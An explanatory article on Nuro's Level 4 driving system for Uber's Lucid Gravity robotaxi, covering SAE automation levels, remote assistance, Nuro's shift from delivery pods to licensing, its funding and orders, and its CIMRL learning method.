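# Nuro's Level 4 driving system and the Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor computer in the Uber robotaxi

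## Level 4 driving and who supplies what in the Uber robotaxi

Uber plans to offer rides in a self-driving taxi, or robotaxi, in the San Francisco Bay Area. The car is the Gravity, an electric SUV made by Lucid. Nuro, a company that began with delivery robots, supplies the driving system, which runs on Nvidia's in-vehicle computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. As of early December 2026, the public cannot book a ride. The partners began testing without a safety operator in the car in November and plan to open the service in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*.

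### The levels of driving automation

Nuro describes the system as Level 4, a term from the engineers' association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. SAE discourages looser words such as "self-driving" because people apply them to anything from an assistance feature to a car driving with no one inside.

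SAE's definition of driving covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, choosing manoeuvres such as lane changes, and signalling. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave. SAE separately defines the "fallback" as the response when equipment fails or when the car is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for. If the trip cannot continue, the fallback ends in a "minimal risk condition", which is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights flashing.

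| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
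| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the system both steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road. The person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to watch throughout and step in at once when necessary. At Level 4 nobody in the car has that duty. Someone in the driver's seat is a passenger and may fall asleep; if a part fails, the system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. The ability to stop safely without human help separates Level 4 from Level 3, where a person may look away from the road but must respond when the system prompts them to step in.

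The levels describe the roles that the human and the system are designed to have. A person who negligently ignores the road while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver. Because these roles are technical, a car's level does not settle who is liable after a crash.

The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE states that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. "Level 4" on the Gravity therefore describes what Nuro intends the system to do, not how well it performs. Because the level depends on intent, the robotaxi was already a Level 4 car when every test drive had a safety operator, a trained person in the driver's seat who could take over. SAE says it is incorrect to reclassify such a test car as Level 2.

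Nuro also markets a driver-assistance product as ["Level 2++"](), alongside its Level 4 system.

Nuro uses the plus signs to suggest more capability than ordinary driver assistance, but SAE has no intermediate levels, so the person at the wheel is still responsible for driving with any Level 2 product.

### The operational design domain

Every level from 1 to 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out nearly everything that makes driving hard. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. A claim of Level 4 therefore means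 little unless the company states the ODD.

At Level 4 the system has to enforce these limits itself. It must refuse to start outside its ODD, and it must reach a safe stop if the car is about to leave the ODD and no one takes over. SAE allows brief changes that the system can handle, so a passing shower or a few metres of worn lane markings need not trigger a stop. A company may also set limits narrower than the technology requires for commercial reasons, such as expected revenue or its appetite for risk.

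In an interview for Hawkins's *Why Nuro thinks being a robotaxi ‘second mover’ gives it an advantage* (2026), Nuro's co-founder and co-chief executive, Dave Ferguson, promised that the robotaxi would have a "very broad" operational design domain (ODD) from the first day. It would include unprotected intersections, where a turning car has no dedicated signal to stop oncoming traffic. Freeways might come later, and the first service area would not cover the whole South Bay. His description includes no speeds, hours or weather limits, which a reader would need to compare the service with a rival's.

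The ODD also determines what equipment the car needs, as Tilo Schwarz of Nuro explained in a 2026 interview with Juergen Dickmann for the trade publication DVN. High speeds require long-range sensors because the car travels farther before it can stop. Streets full of pedestrians and cyclists require good coverage close to the car and a way to handle people hidden behind parked vehicles. Nuro says it sets the ODD and its safety goals first, then chooses sensors based on them.

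### From the kerb to the brakes

Whatever its ODD, a self-driving system has to turn raw measurements into steering and braking. Engineers usually divide that work into sensing, perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph, about 11 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead.

For sensing, the Gravity robotaxi carries cameras, lidar and radar, according to Nuro. Cameras record colour and shape, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Perception then turns these measurements into objects. For example, it identifies a patch of pixels and a cluster of laser returns as one pedestrian moving towards the lane at walking pace. Localization works out where the car is, usually by matching sensor data against a map, so that the system can tell whether the pedestrian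 is entering the car's lane or a parking bay beside it.

Prediction estimates what may happen next. The pedestrian will probably keep walking and be in front of the car in less than two seconds, but might stop or step back. Planning chooses a path and a speed that are safe in each of these cases. Because there is a cyclist in the next lane, the car plans to brake rather than swerve. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and small steering corrections. The sequence repeats many times a second, so if the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb, the car soon releases the brakes.

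Firm braking, at 4 metres per second squared, stops the car in a little under 16 metres. That leaves just over 4 metres, or a little less than four tenths of a second at this speed, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take hold.

### Separate modules or one network

In a modular system, each of these steps is a separate piece of software with a defined output. Perception might produce a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction adds likely paths, and planning works from those. Engineers can check each stage, so if the car brakes too late, they can find out whether perception missed a pedestrian or planning left too small a margin. The drawback is that information can be lost between stages. If the list does not include where a pedestrian is looking, planning cannot use that clue, even if the cameras recorded it clearly.

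An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one neural network, trained on examples of driving to turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. Engineers do not have to decide in advance which details matter. Schwarz gave the example of a police officer waving traffic through, where nobody can write a rule for every gesture but a network can learn from many instances. But with a pure end-to-end model, developers have little to inspect between the camera image and the plan. When the car brakes late, they have no obvious place to look for the cause. They also cannot easily test one ability on its own, such as how well the system detects a particular object in rain at a given distance.

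Schwarz gave that difficulty as one reason Nuro chose a hybrid architecture, which combines learned driving with readable intermediate outputs and separate safety checks. The argument about testing seems plausible, but Nuro is selling the design, and Schwarz offered no figures showing that hybrids drive more safely than purely end-to-end systems.

### The four companies

Nuro supplies the driving system, called the Nuro Driver, which includes the software, the sensors and the computer that runs the software. The company tries to keep the software largely independent of the vehicle. Schwarz said the connection to a car can be compact, with the system sending steering, braking and acceleration commands and the car returning status and safety signals. Nuro once built its own lidar and radar but now buys sensors from established automotive suppliers.

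Lucid builds the Gravity and installs the sensors and computer on its production line in Casa Grande, Arizona, so the finished cars don't have to be retrofitted. Nuro and Lucid work together on the integration because the sensors have to fit the body and the software has to operate the brakes and steering.

Nvidia supplies the Thor computer, which runs the driving software, and the lowest layers of software, which Schwarz described as device drivers and platform components beneath the operating system. Nuro makes everything above those layers, including the software it wrote and trained to recognise pedestrians and plan stops. Schwarz added that Nuro wants its software to be able to run on more than one make of computer, to reduce risk and reach more customers.

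Uber licenses the Nuro Driver, buys the finished cars and will offer the rides exclusively through its app. It will also run the depots and manage remote assistance, Ferguson told Hawkins. Nuro says third-party fleet partners will share in owning and operating the vehicles, so Uber need not own them all. Kothari listed Tesla, Waymo and Zoox as already offering driverless paid rides in the United States, and each has its own app.

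### Remote assistance

Remote assistance is advice from a person outside the car when the driving system meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. An assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. The system still steers and brakes in both cases. If the remote person steered and braked instead, SAE would call it remote driving, which it does not count as automation.

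Ferguson made the same distinction to Hawkins, rejecting the picture of someone in a dark room driving a car as if playing a video game. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US Senate that assistants at the trucking company Aurora cannot steer or brake its vehicles, and that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's assistants, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

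Nuro was one of seven companies that Markey's office had questioned, and it reported a one-way signal delay of 200 milliseconds between car and assistant. If the return signal takes as long, a car at 25 mph travels about 4.5 metres during the round trip, not counting the time the assistant needs to think. That is slightly more than the whole margin in the pedestrian example. An assistant can help a car that has stopped in front of roadworks but cannot react in time if the car fails to notice someone stepping off the kerb. Nuro gave the figure in March 2026, before its driverless tests of the Gravity, and the delay may differ in the service Uber will manage.

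The office also cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding has limited relevance to systems in which the remote person only advises, and the office acknowledged that nobody has established what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants step in. Markey's office argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Under SAE's definition, it would not, as long as the car does all the driving and can reach a safe stop unaided. A system that depended on a remote person for the fallback would be Level 3. Frequency still matters because a car waiting for advice may be blocking a street, and because assistants cost money. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo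 told the senator it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis. With roughly 43 cars per assistant, they cannot watch every car continuously, but we cannot tell from this ratio how many requests a car sends in a day.

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. His office countered with a case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. In the Uber robotaxi, a team managed by Uber would give the advice and Nuro's software would accept or reject it, so preventing the same mistake would depend on both companies.

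## From delivery robots to licensing the driving system, 2016 to 2025

For its first eight years, Nuro tried to do most of this work itself. Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu founded the company in 2016 after leaving Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo the same year. Zhu had led the project's perception team and helped build its simulations, according to Nuro, and Ferguson had run its teams for computer vision and for predicting what other road users would do. They started with small pods that had room only for goods, rather than with a taxi.

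### What an empty vehicle made easier

Andrew Clare, Nuro's chief technology officer in 2024, explained the choice in an interview by saying "we don't really care about the comfort of the pizza" (Wessling, 2024, *Nuro to start licensing its autonomy platform to automotive OEMs*). The system had to protect only the people outside the vehicle, because nobody was aboard.

Because a delivery pod carries no passengers, it can brake hard whenever the software's confidence is low. In the earlier example, a car at 25 mph needed almost 16 metres to stop when it braked firmly. Braking twice as hard, which good tyres can manage on a dry road, would stop it in under 8 metres. A robotaxi can also brake that hard in an emergency, but few passengers would ride again if it did so several times a trip.

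Perception software deals in probabilities, so engineers have to decide how much evidence of an obstacle is enough to make the vehicle brake. If they require little evidence, the vehicle misses fewer pedestrians but also stops for shadows and drifting steam. Such a false alarm delays a delivery pod by a few seconds and may damage some of its cargo. A driver following too closely can also run into the back of the pod, but there is no passenger inside to frighten or injure.

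The pods were also slow. The R2, Nuro's second model, belonged to a federal class of low-speed vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph. Nuro's 2026 permit for driverless tests of the Gravity allows speeds up to 45 mph, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, and a car at 45 mph needs about 50 metres to stop under firm braking. The Gravity's cameras and lidar therefore have to detect pedestrians from much farther away than the R2's did.

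Deliveries did not test other parts of a taxi's job. Customers came out to the pod and took their order from a compartment, whereas a robotaxi has to find its passenger on a crowded street, stop where an opening door will not hit a cyclist, and wait while someone loads a suitcase. Hawkins wrote in The Verge in May 2026 that Nuro had no experience with passengers, although Uber employees had by then begun riding in test cars with a safety operator. Ferguson argued in the same interview that the technology transfers easily from groceries to people. That is plausible for recognising pedestrians and obeying traffic lights, which both jobs require, but deliveries could not show whether passengers would find the ride comfortable.

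### The R1, R2 and R3

Nuro's first model, the R1, carried groceries for the supermarket chain Kroger in Scottsdale, Arizona, from late 2018. The R2 followed in 2020. US vehicle safety rules were written for vehicles with human drivers and require equipment, such as side mirrors, that a vehicle with no seats does not need. In February 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration exempted the R2 from some of these rules and allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 of them over two years, the first such exemption for a developer of self-driving vehicles. The exemption covered only equipment and did not certify how well the R2 drove. The robotaxi should not need one, since Lucid bases it on a Gravity already certified for sale to ordinary drivers.

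In December 2020, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Nuro the first permit it had issued for deploying self-driving vehicles rather than testing them. The permit limited the R2 to 25 mph, fair weather, and streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less. Under these limits, Nuro became the first company to charge for driverless deliveries in the state, according to Hawkins in *Nuro is branching out into robotaxis and personally owned autonomous vehicles*. The robotaxi needs separate permits, which Nuro has been seeking since 2026.

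Demand looked strong during the pandemic, when Ferguson told The Business of Business that retailers had once seen contactless delivery as "nice-to-have" but now saw it as a major advantage. Over the years Nuro worked with Domino's, Walmart, FedEx, 7-Eleven and Kroger. Uber was also a delivery partner before it ordered any robotaxis.

Even so, the fleet stayed small. In September 2024, Hawkins reported that Nuro was running a few delivery vehicles in California and Texas, and that its vehicles had covered a little over 1 million miles autonomously since the company began. Clare said there had been no major safety incident in that time. The total combines miles driven by the R1, the R2 and Toyota Priuses that Nuro had fitted with its sensors, so we can't tell from it how far the pods travelled with nobody aboard.

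In January 2022, Nuro unveiled the R3, which was meant to take the business beyond pilots. Nuro designed it to reach 45 mph and gave it an external airbag to protect pedestrians. BYD, a Chinese carmaker, developed the electric motors and batteries for Nuro's vehicles. Nuro planned a factory in Nevada but delayed production in 2023.

### Why the delivery plan failed

Nuro was designing its own vehicles, having a partner manufacture them, and owning and running the fleet. Retailers would pay only for the deliveries. Ferguson later said in SoftBank Vision Fund's interview *Dave Ferguson* that expanding this way would have taken billions of dollars, and that the cost of capital "skyrocketed" in 2022. When interest rates rise, investors demand a higher return, which makes it much harder to fund a plan that requires heavy spending on vehicles years before they earn anything.

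Nuro cut 20% of its staff in 2022, about 300 people. In 2023 it cut another 30% and paused its commercial expansion, which Hawkins attributed to rising costs. If the company hired nobody in between, the two rounds reduced its staff from about 1,500 to about 840.

In September 2024 Nuro announced that it would license the Nuro Driver to carmakers and fleet operators. Clare told Hawkins that Nuro was doing so because the technology had become good enough for more than deliveries and carmakers had begun planning vehicles that could accept a Level 4 system. In 2016 no carmaker was seriously planning such a vehicle, so Nuro would have had to build a passenger car itself, which Clare thought would cost too much for an independent company. Clare also told Wessling that suitable sensors and computers had barely existed when Nuro started, but that by 2024 carmakers were fitting capable lidar and radar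 to ordinary cars.

Ferguson later said more bluntly, "Our strategy turned out to be wrong." He still credited progress in AI, but he also cited a lack of capital, which Clare had not given as a reason. The order of events supports Ferguson, since the job cuts and the R3's delay came more than a year before the move to licensing. Better software and willing carmakers help to explain why Nuro could turn to licensing once it could no longer afford to build its own fleet.

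Hawkins raised tariffs as another possible motive, because the US government was preparing steep new ones on Chinese electric vehicles and Nuro depended on BYD. A Nuro spokesperson said tariffs had played no part in the decision.

### What Nuro licenses, and who pays

Nuro offers robotaxi and delivery fleets a Level 4 version of its driving system, with tools for remote staff. It offers carmakers a range of versions, from Level 2, including the "Level 2++" product, up to Level 4 in privately owned cars. Some of the functions Nuro lists, such as parking and lane changes at the driver's request, make sense only with an owner at the wheel. Nuro also sells its development tools, which a carmaker could use to improve its own system.

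A Level 2 product could reach customers sooner, because the car needs none of the permits California requires for driverless vehicles. But unlike a Level 4 car, it has to check that the driver is paying attention and make clear what it can and cannot handle. Clare said Nuro wanted to rely on carmakers for this, since they had been working on it for years.

Licensing moves the largest costs to other companies. In a robotaxi fleet, the operator or its financial partners pay for the vehicles and recover the cost from fares. In a private car, the carmaker would pay Nuro and recover the cost from the buyer. Nuro still has to pay for developing and testing the software, but it no longer has to buy a vehicle for every delivery route it adds. Its product page gives no prices, so outsiders cannot work out how many cars would need to use the system before licence income covered development and testing.

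The arrangement works only if the software can move between vehicles. When one company designs both, its code can come to depend on details of the vehicle, such as where each sensor sits and how quickly the brakes respond. Nuro says its earlier software was hard to reuse because it was tightly integrated with its delivery vehicle in this way. A licensed system has to keep such details in a thin layer that engineers can replace for each new car, which is the purpose of the compact connection Schwarz described.

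There is some evidence that Nuro has managed this. Nuro says it has fitted the system to 10 vehicle platforms. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, told Browning (2026) in an interview for *Nuro's bet on becoming the "Android" for autonomous vehicles* that engineers took about seven weeks to get their first Gravity driving itself on a closed course. That is quick, but a closed course doesn't have the everyday traffic of city streets. Browning pointed out that a large fleet also needs validation in each city, with its own roads and regulators, and the seven weeks don't include that work.

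### The July 2025 agreement with Uber and Lucid

Wessling reported that Nuro had no plans for a robotaxi service when it announced the licensing model. Ten months later, in July 2025, Nuro, Uber and Lucid announced one.

Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US financial regulators, summarises Lucid's contract with Uber for the cars and reproduces it with some passages removed. Uber and its fleet partners agreed to buy at least 20,000 modified Gravity cars over the six years after production starts, which is targeted for late 2026. That averages about 3,300 a year, roughly the size of Waymo's entire fleet in May 2026.

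The minimum holds only if Lucid keeps making the ordinary Gravity, reaches agreed quality levels and fills orders on time. In Lucid's summary, the order does not depend on Nuro getting the software approved for driverless service. The removed passages of the full contract may include that condition, since it would be surprising if Uber had agreed to take thousands of robotaxis that could not legally carry passengers.

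Under the contract, Nuro is the software provider and is not a subcontractor of Lucid, and the lidar, radar, cameras and computer count as parts of the car. Uber therefore presumably pays for that hardware in the price of the car and pays Nuro separately for the software. Nuro did not sign this contract, and the filing does not show what Uber pays per car or per mile for the driving.

Uber also agreed to buy $300 million of Lucid's shares. Lucid said it would use the money for one-off engineering costs, including the design and development of the modified Gravity, and for general purposes. Transport Topics reported that part of it would pay for adapting the assembly line to install Nuro's hardware. Under the delivery plan, Nuro would have had to fund this kind of work itself.

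### The 2025 funding round

Nuro raised $203 million in 2025. It announced $106 million in April, from investors including T. Rowe Price, Fidelity, Tiger Global and Greylock. The remaining $97 million came in August, after the robotaxi announcement, from six investors including Uber and Nvidia. By then Nuro had raised more than $2.3 billion since its founding. In September 2026, Browning put the total at about $2.5 billion.

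The round valued Nuro at $6 billion, about 30% less than its $8.6 billion valuation in 2021. A Nuro spokesperson told Reuters that the change reflected "broader market conditions", and Reuters noted that many start-ups that had become valuable in the 2021 boom were accepting lower valuations. Market conditions probably explain part of the fall. But Nuro had also dropped its original business and shed about two fifths of its staff since 2021, and investors are unlikely to have ignored that.

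Nuro did not publish how much each of the six investors contributed to the $97 million it raised in August. At a $6 billion valuation, the full amount would buy about 1.6% of the company, so Nvidia's stake from this round must be smaller. Nvidia also sells Nuro the computer in the car and the chips Nuro uses to train its models.

Uber has committed more to Nuro than it paid in August. Transport Topics described separate investments of several hundred million dollars in each of the two partners. Uber's payments to Nuro depend on a schedule of development and commercial milestones, and the August round included only the first part. All the investors in that round together put in $97 million, so most of Uber's commitment must still have been conditional. Nuro's announcement did not list the milestones, but the start of driverless testing would be an obvious one. That testing began in November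 2026, according to *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026).

Clare had presented Nuro's independence as a selling point in 2024. A carmaker might hesitate to depend on Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, or on Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, but Nuro had no such owner. Uber's investment gives other ride-hailing companies a reason to hesitate before building their services on Nuro's system, even though Uber does not own Nuro.

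### A larger order, mostly for a different car

Uber and Lucid expanded the agreement in April 2026. According to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Uber committed to at least 25,000 robotaxis based on the Midsize, a cheaper model that Lucid has not yet started producing, and raised its total commitment to 35,000 cars. It also bought another $200 million of Lucid's shares.

| | July 2025 | April 2026 |
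|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of Gravity robotaxis | 20,000 | 10,000 (by subtraction) |
| Minimum number of Midsize robotaxis | None | 25,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Uber's investment in Lucid | $300 million | $500 million |
| Target for start of production | Late 2026 (Gravity) | Late 2028 (Midsize) |

Lucid does not state the new figure for the Gravity, but subtracting the 25,000 Midsize cars from the total of 35,000 leaves 10,000. The original contract let later orders count partly against the first, so the order for the Gravity, which Nuro is now testing, appears to have halved even though the total rose by 75%. Electrek reported the enlarged order as 35,000 Gravity robotaxis, which does not match the filing.

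Seven in ten of the 35,000 cars now depend on a model due to enter production in late 2028, and Uber would have six years from then to buy them. The conditions resemble those of 2025. Lucid has to keep making the ordinary Midsize and deliver on time, and it also needs local approvals for sales outside the United States. The total is better read as a plan that could run until 2034 than as demand already secured.

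The reason for the switch is cost. Lucid plans a starting price below $50,000 for the Midsize, according to its announcement, reproduced by its law firm, O'Melveny (2026). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the car offers "an even clearer path to stronger unit economics", meaning a better margin on each vehicle. At $50,000 each, 25,000 cars would cost $1.25 billion, excluding sensors. That is about half of all the money Nuro has raised in ten years, which helps explain why Nuro no longer wants to own a fleet.

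Nuro now relies on partners to raise the capital. On the day Uber agreed to invest its extra $200 million, Lucid's majority shareholder, an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, agreed to put $550 million into Lucid. The affiliate also increased its loan facility for the company to about $2.5 billion. Uber owned 11.5% of Lucid after the April purchase, Electrek reported. If Lucid ran short of money or fell behind on production, Nuro would have fewer cars to put its software in.

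The published terms also do not confirm that Nuro will supply the driving system for all 35,000 vehicles. Lucid named Nuro as the software provider in its summary of the 2025 contract, but in its summary of the second contract it mentioned "certain autonomous driving hardware" for the Midsize and named no software company. Nuro is still the most likely supplier for the whole order, because Browning treated it as Nuro's and Lucid's announcement presented the enlargement as part of the partnership among the three companies.

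### Customers since the change

Carmakers were supposed to be half of the licensing business. In September 2024 Clare described "very active conversations" with them, and Nuro said customers could start licensing immediately. Twenty months later, Hawkins reported that Nuro had yet to announce a deal to put the system in driver-assistance products or privately owned cars. Browning's September 2026 article names no such customer either, and says Nuro expects to reach private cars eventually. The 10 platforms are not evidence of deals with carmakers, since fitting the system to a vehicle does not require its maker to buy anything. The R1, the R2 and the Prius could account for three of them.

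The closest thing to a direct test came in October 2026, when Bolt, a European ride-hailing company that competes with Uber, chose Nvidia, not Nuro, to supply the driving software for its Lucid robotaxis. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that Bolt plans to run at least 25,000 of the cars in Europe using Nvidia's Alpamayo software, and will start by collecting data in Madrid in 2027. The cars will use Lucid's Midsize platform, the same one Uber has ordered. Nuro's experience of fitting its system to a Lucid was evidently not enough to win the contract. Nvidia is also Nuro's computer supplier and one of its shareholders.

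Bolt may have chosen another supplier for reasons that had little to do with the quality of Nuro's driving. It might not have wanted to depend on a company partly financed by Uber, or it might have preferred to buy the software and computer together. Neither Bolt's plans nor Uber's have yet produced a public service, so the two systems can't be compared on their performance in one. The deal does support Nuro's prediction of how the industry would divide the work, since Bolt will own and operate the fleet, Lucid will build the cars and a third company will supply the driving system.

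Chapin compares the Nuro Driver to Android, the phone software that many manufacturers use, and expects only a few companies ever to achieve safe Level 4 driving. If so, each could license its system widely. But Nvidia could well be one of those companies, and it already does business with many of the carmakers Nuro would like to sign. Uber had more than a dozen self-driving partners by July 2025 and does not intend to rely on Nuro alone. Chapin accepts that Uber wants to be a marketplace in which suppliers compete.

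Chapin argues against doing everything in-house because it takes enormous amounts of capital. That was plainly true for Nuro. Waymo, which develops its driving system and runs its own taxi service, had Alphabet's funding and by May 2026 was completing roughly 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Electrek. Waymo's lead suggests that Nuro gave up the integrated model because it could not afford it, but does not show which model works better for a company that can. Nuro's licensing business still depends on one announced robotaxi programme, and on persuading Uber to keep buying from it as rival systems reach the same app.

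## How Nuro taught its system to drive from data, 2023 to 2025

Nuro paused its commercial expansion in 2023, and over the next two years it replaced many of its hand-written driving rules with models that learn from data. It also began to write about the work. Nuro labels nine of its 2024 blog posts as research, and no earlier ones.

Nuro's engineers obtained the 2024 results on earlier vehicles and in simulation, before the company had a robotaxi programme. The general approach carried over to the Gravity, since the hybrid architecture Schwarz described also relies on learned driving. We don't know whether the car uses any of the models from these years, and Nuro introduced a newer network, the Universal Autonomy Model, in 2026.

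### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a model on recordings of people driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model receives the situation at one moment (the lanes, the route, the nearby road users) and predicts what the human driver did next. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recordings.

Cloning is weakest in situations that the recordings rarely include. Human drivers seldom have near-crashes, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of one, and more hours of ordinary driving add very few. *CIMRL*, a paper from Nuro (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), gave this as one reason not to rely on cloning alone.

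Their other reason was that small errors compound. Suppose the model steers slightly too far right, putting the car 20 centimetres from where a person would have driven. People rarely drive there, so the model has fewer examples to copy and its next prediction is slightly worse, which takes the car farther from anything in the recordings. After several seconds the car may be heading for the kerb, although no single error was large.

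Engineers can easily miss this problem in an open-loop test, which only compares each prediction with the recording. The car starts every step from the human's position, so errors never build up. In a closed-loop test, the model's own steering and braking determine where the car is at the next step, as they would on a road.

### Trial and error in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. It can therefore learn from situations that no human driver recorded, including its own mistakes. Because it has to make those mistakes to learn from them, the early training takes place in a simulator.

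Choosing the reward is difficult. A car rewarded only for progress may learn to push through traffic, but a huge penalty for any collision may teach it never to move. *CaRL* (2025), a study of learned planning done outside Nuro, notes that early systems with simple rewards, such as rewarding high speed and ending the run at any infraction, succeeded only on roads without other traffic. It proposes a reward that depends mainly on completing the route.

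The other difficulty is the number of attempts a model needs. In *Enabling Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Booher, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented the method at Nuro as involving infrastructure and simulation as well as training. In *Scaling Is All You Need* (2023), another group started from 6,000 hours of human driving in San Francisco and trained a model with 25 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, for 2.5 billion simulated steps. If each step covered a tenth of a second, that would be almost eight years of non-stop driving. Their model failed 64% less often than the best earlier method they compared it with.

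### How CIMRL chooses a path

In CIMRL, short for "Combining IMitation and Reinforcement Learning", a model trained by imitation proposes paths, and a model trained by reinforcement learning picks one.

At each decision, a "motion generator" lists paths the car could follow over the next few seconds, each a series of positions and headings. The generator can be a network trained on human driving, a conventional planning program or both, and the number of paths can vary from moment to moment. A short list of sensible paths makes training much easier, because the system does not have to learn by trial and error that cars keep to their lanes.

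CIMRL then gives each path two scores. The task value, Q_task, estimates how much reward will follow if the car takes the path, chiefly for progress along the route. The risk value, Q_risk, estimates how much harm will follow, such as collisions. For a situation s and a path a, the risk value is

Q_risk(s, a) = E [ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ]

where C₀ is the cost at the current step, C₁ the cost at the next step, and so on. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant costs count for less. E stands for the average over the ways the scene might develop. The task value has the same form, with rewards in place of costs and a discount of its own.

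The aim is to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping expected risk below a limit, ε. Two learned policies, or rules for choosing, share the work:

- If at least one path has Q_risk ≤ ε, the task policy chooses among the paths that meet the limit and favours the one with the highest task value.
- If every path exceeds the limit, the recovery policy takes over and favours the path with the lowest risk value.

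Control returns to the task policy as soon as an acceptable path is available again. Booher and colleagues adapted this division from an earlier method called Recovery RL.

The example below uses the pedestrian who steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead, with invented scores and a risk limit of 0.1.

| Path | Task value | Risk value | Task value after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
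| Swerve towards the cyclist | 9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Brake | 6 | 0.05 | 6 |

Only braking meets the limit, so the task policy brakes even though the other paths would make better progress. If the pedestrian had appeared much closer, braking might carry a risk of 0.3. Then no path would meet the limit, and the recovery policy would also brake, because braking would still be the least dangerous choice.

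The last column of the table comes from a further step. A strict limit can make the car change its mind abruptly when a risk estimate flickers around ε. To smooth this out, CIMRL reduces the task value of risky paths before the task policy sees them:

Q_task↓(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) / exp( τ ⌊Q_risk(s, a) / ρ⌋ )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number, so a risk value below ρ leaves the task value unchanged and small errors in the estimate do no harm. The setting τ controls how steeply the task value falls once the risk value reaches ρ. The table uses τ = 1 and ρ = 0.2.

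### How CIMRL learns the scores

Both scores have to come from experience, and useful experience of danger is rare. A collision may also happen many steps after the decision that caused it. If training passes information back only one step at a time, that decision takes a long time to get a bad score.

Booher and colleagues therefore used a method called Tree Backup, which works backwards from the end of each simulated drive. For the task value, the training target at step t is

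G_t = r_t + γ [ π(a′) G_t+1 + Σ π(b) Q_task↓(b) ]

Here r_t is the reward at that step, a′ is the path the car took next, and the sum runs over every path b it could have taken instead. π is the probability that the policy would choose each path. The formula uses the actual outcome for the path the car took and the network's current estimates for the others. The risk calculation works in much the same way, so one pass can update the risk estimates for many decisions that came before a crash.

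The risk calculation is meant to stop at the first failure, so that events after a crash do not affect the score. The paper's formula reverses the two cases from this description, apparently by mistake.

Training can become unstable if the first scores are very wrong, so the engineers also set bounds for the networks. The speed limit caps how far a car can travel in one step, which caps its total progress reward, and risk cannot be negative. With these bounds, they could train the model from scratch.

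The paper's claim of "safety guarantees" is too strong. The limit applies to the network's estimate of risk, so a dangerous path can pass if the network underestimates its risk. CIMRL also cannot choose a path that the generator did not propose. A car that relied on this method would still need independent checks like those Schwarz described.

### What the CIMRL tests found

The first test used Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's public recordings of traffic. The motion generator was MTR, a published network that predicts where road users will go. The engineers compared CIMRL with MTR driving on its own, using either its most probable path or one sampled according to its probabilities. They also compared CIMRL with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method. CIMRL made two decisions a second.

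| Method | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | 29.93 m | 41.29% | 14.22% |
| MTR, random path | 30.78 m | 43.28% | 15.39% |
| SAC | 0.58 m | 18.03% | 24.73% |
| CIMRL | 1.62 m | 16.76% | 21.65% |

CIMRL collided far less often than MTR but left the road about 50% more often. MTR was also a weak baseline, because it was built to predict movement and strayed some 30 metres from the human driver's path when it had to drive. Booher and colleagues explained that MTR sets its goals relative to the car's heading, so a small heading error can place the next goal off the road. They took MTR's poor driving as a warning that a model can do well in open-loop tests but badly in closed-loop ones.

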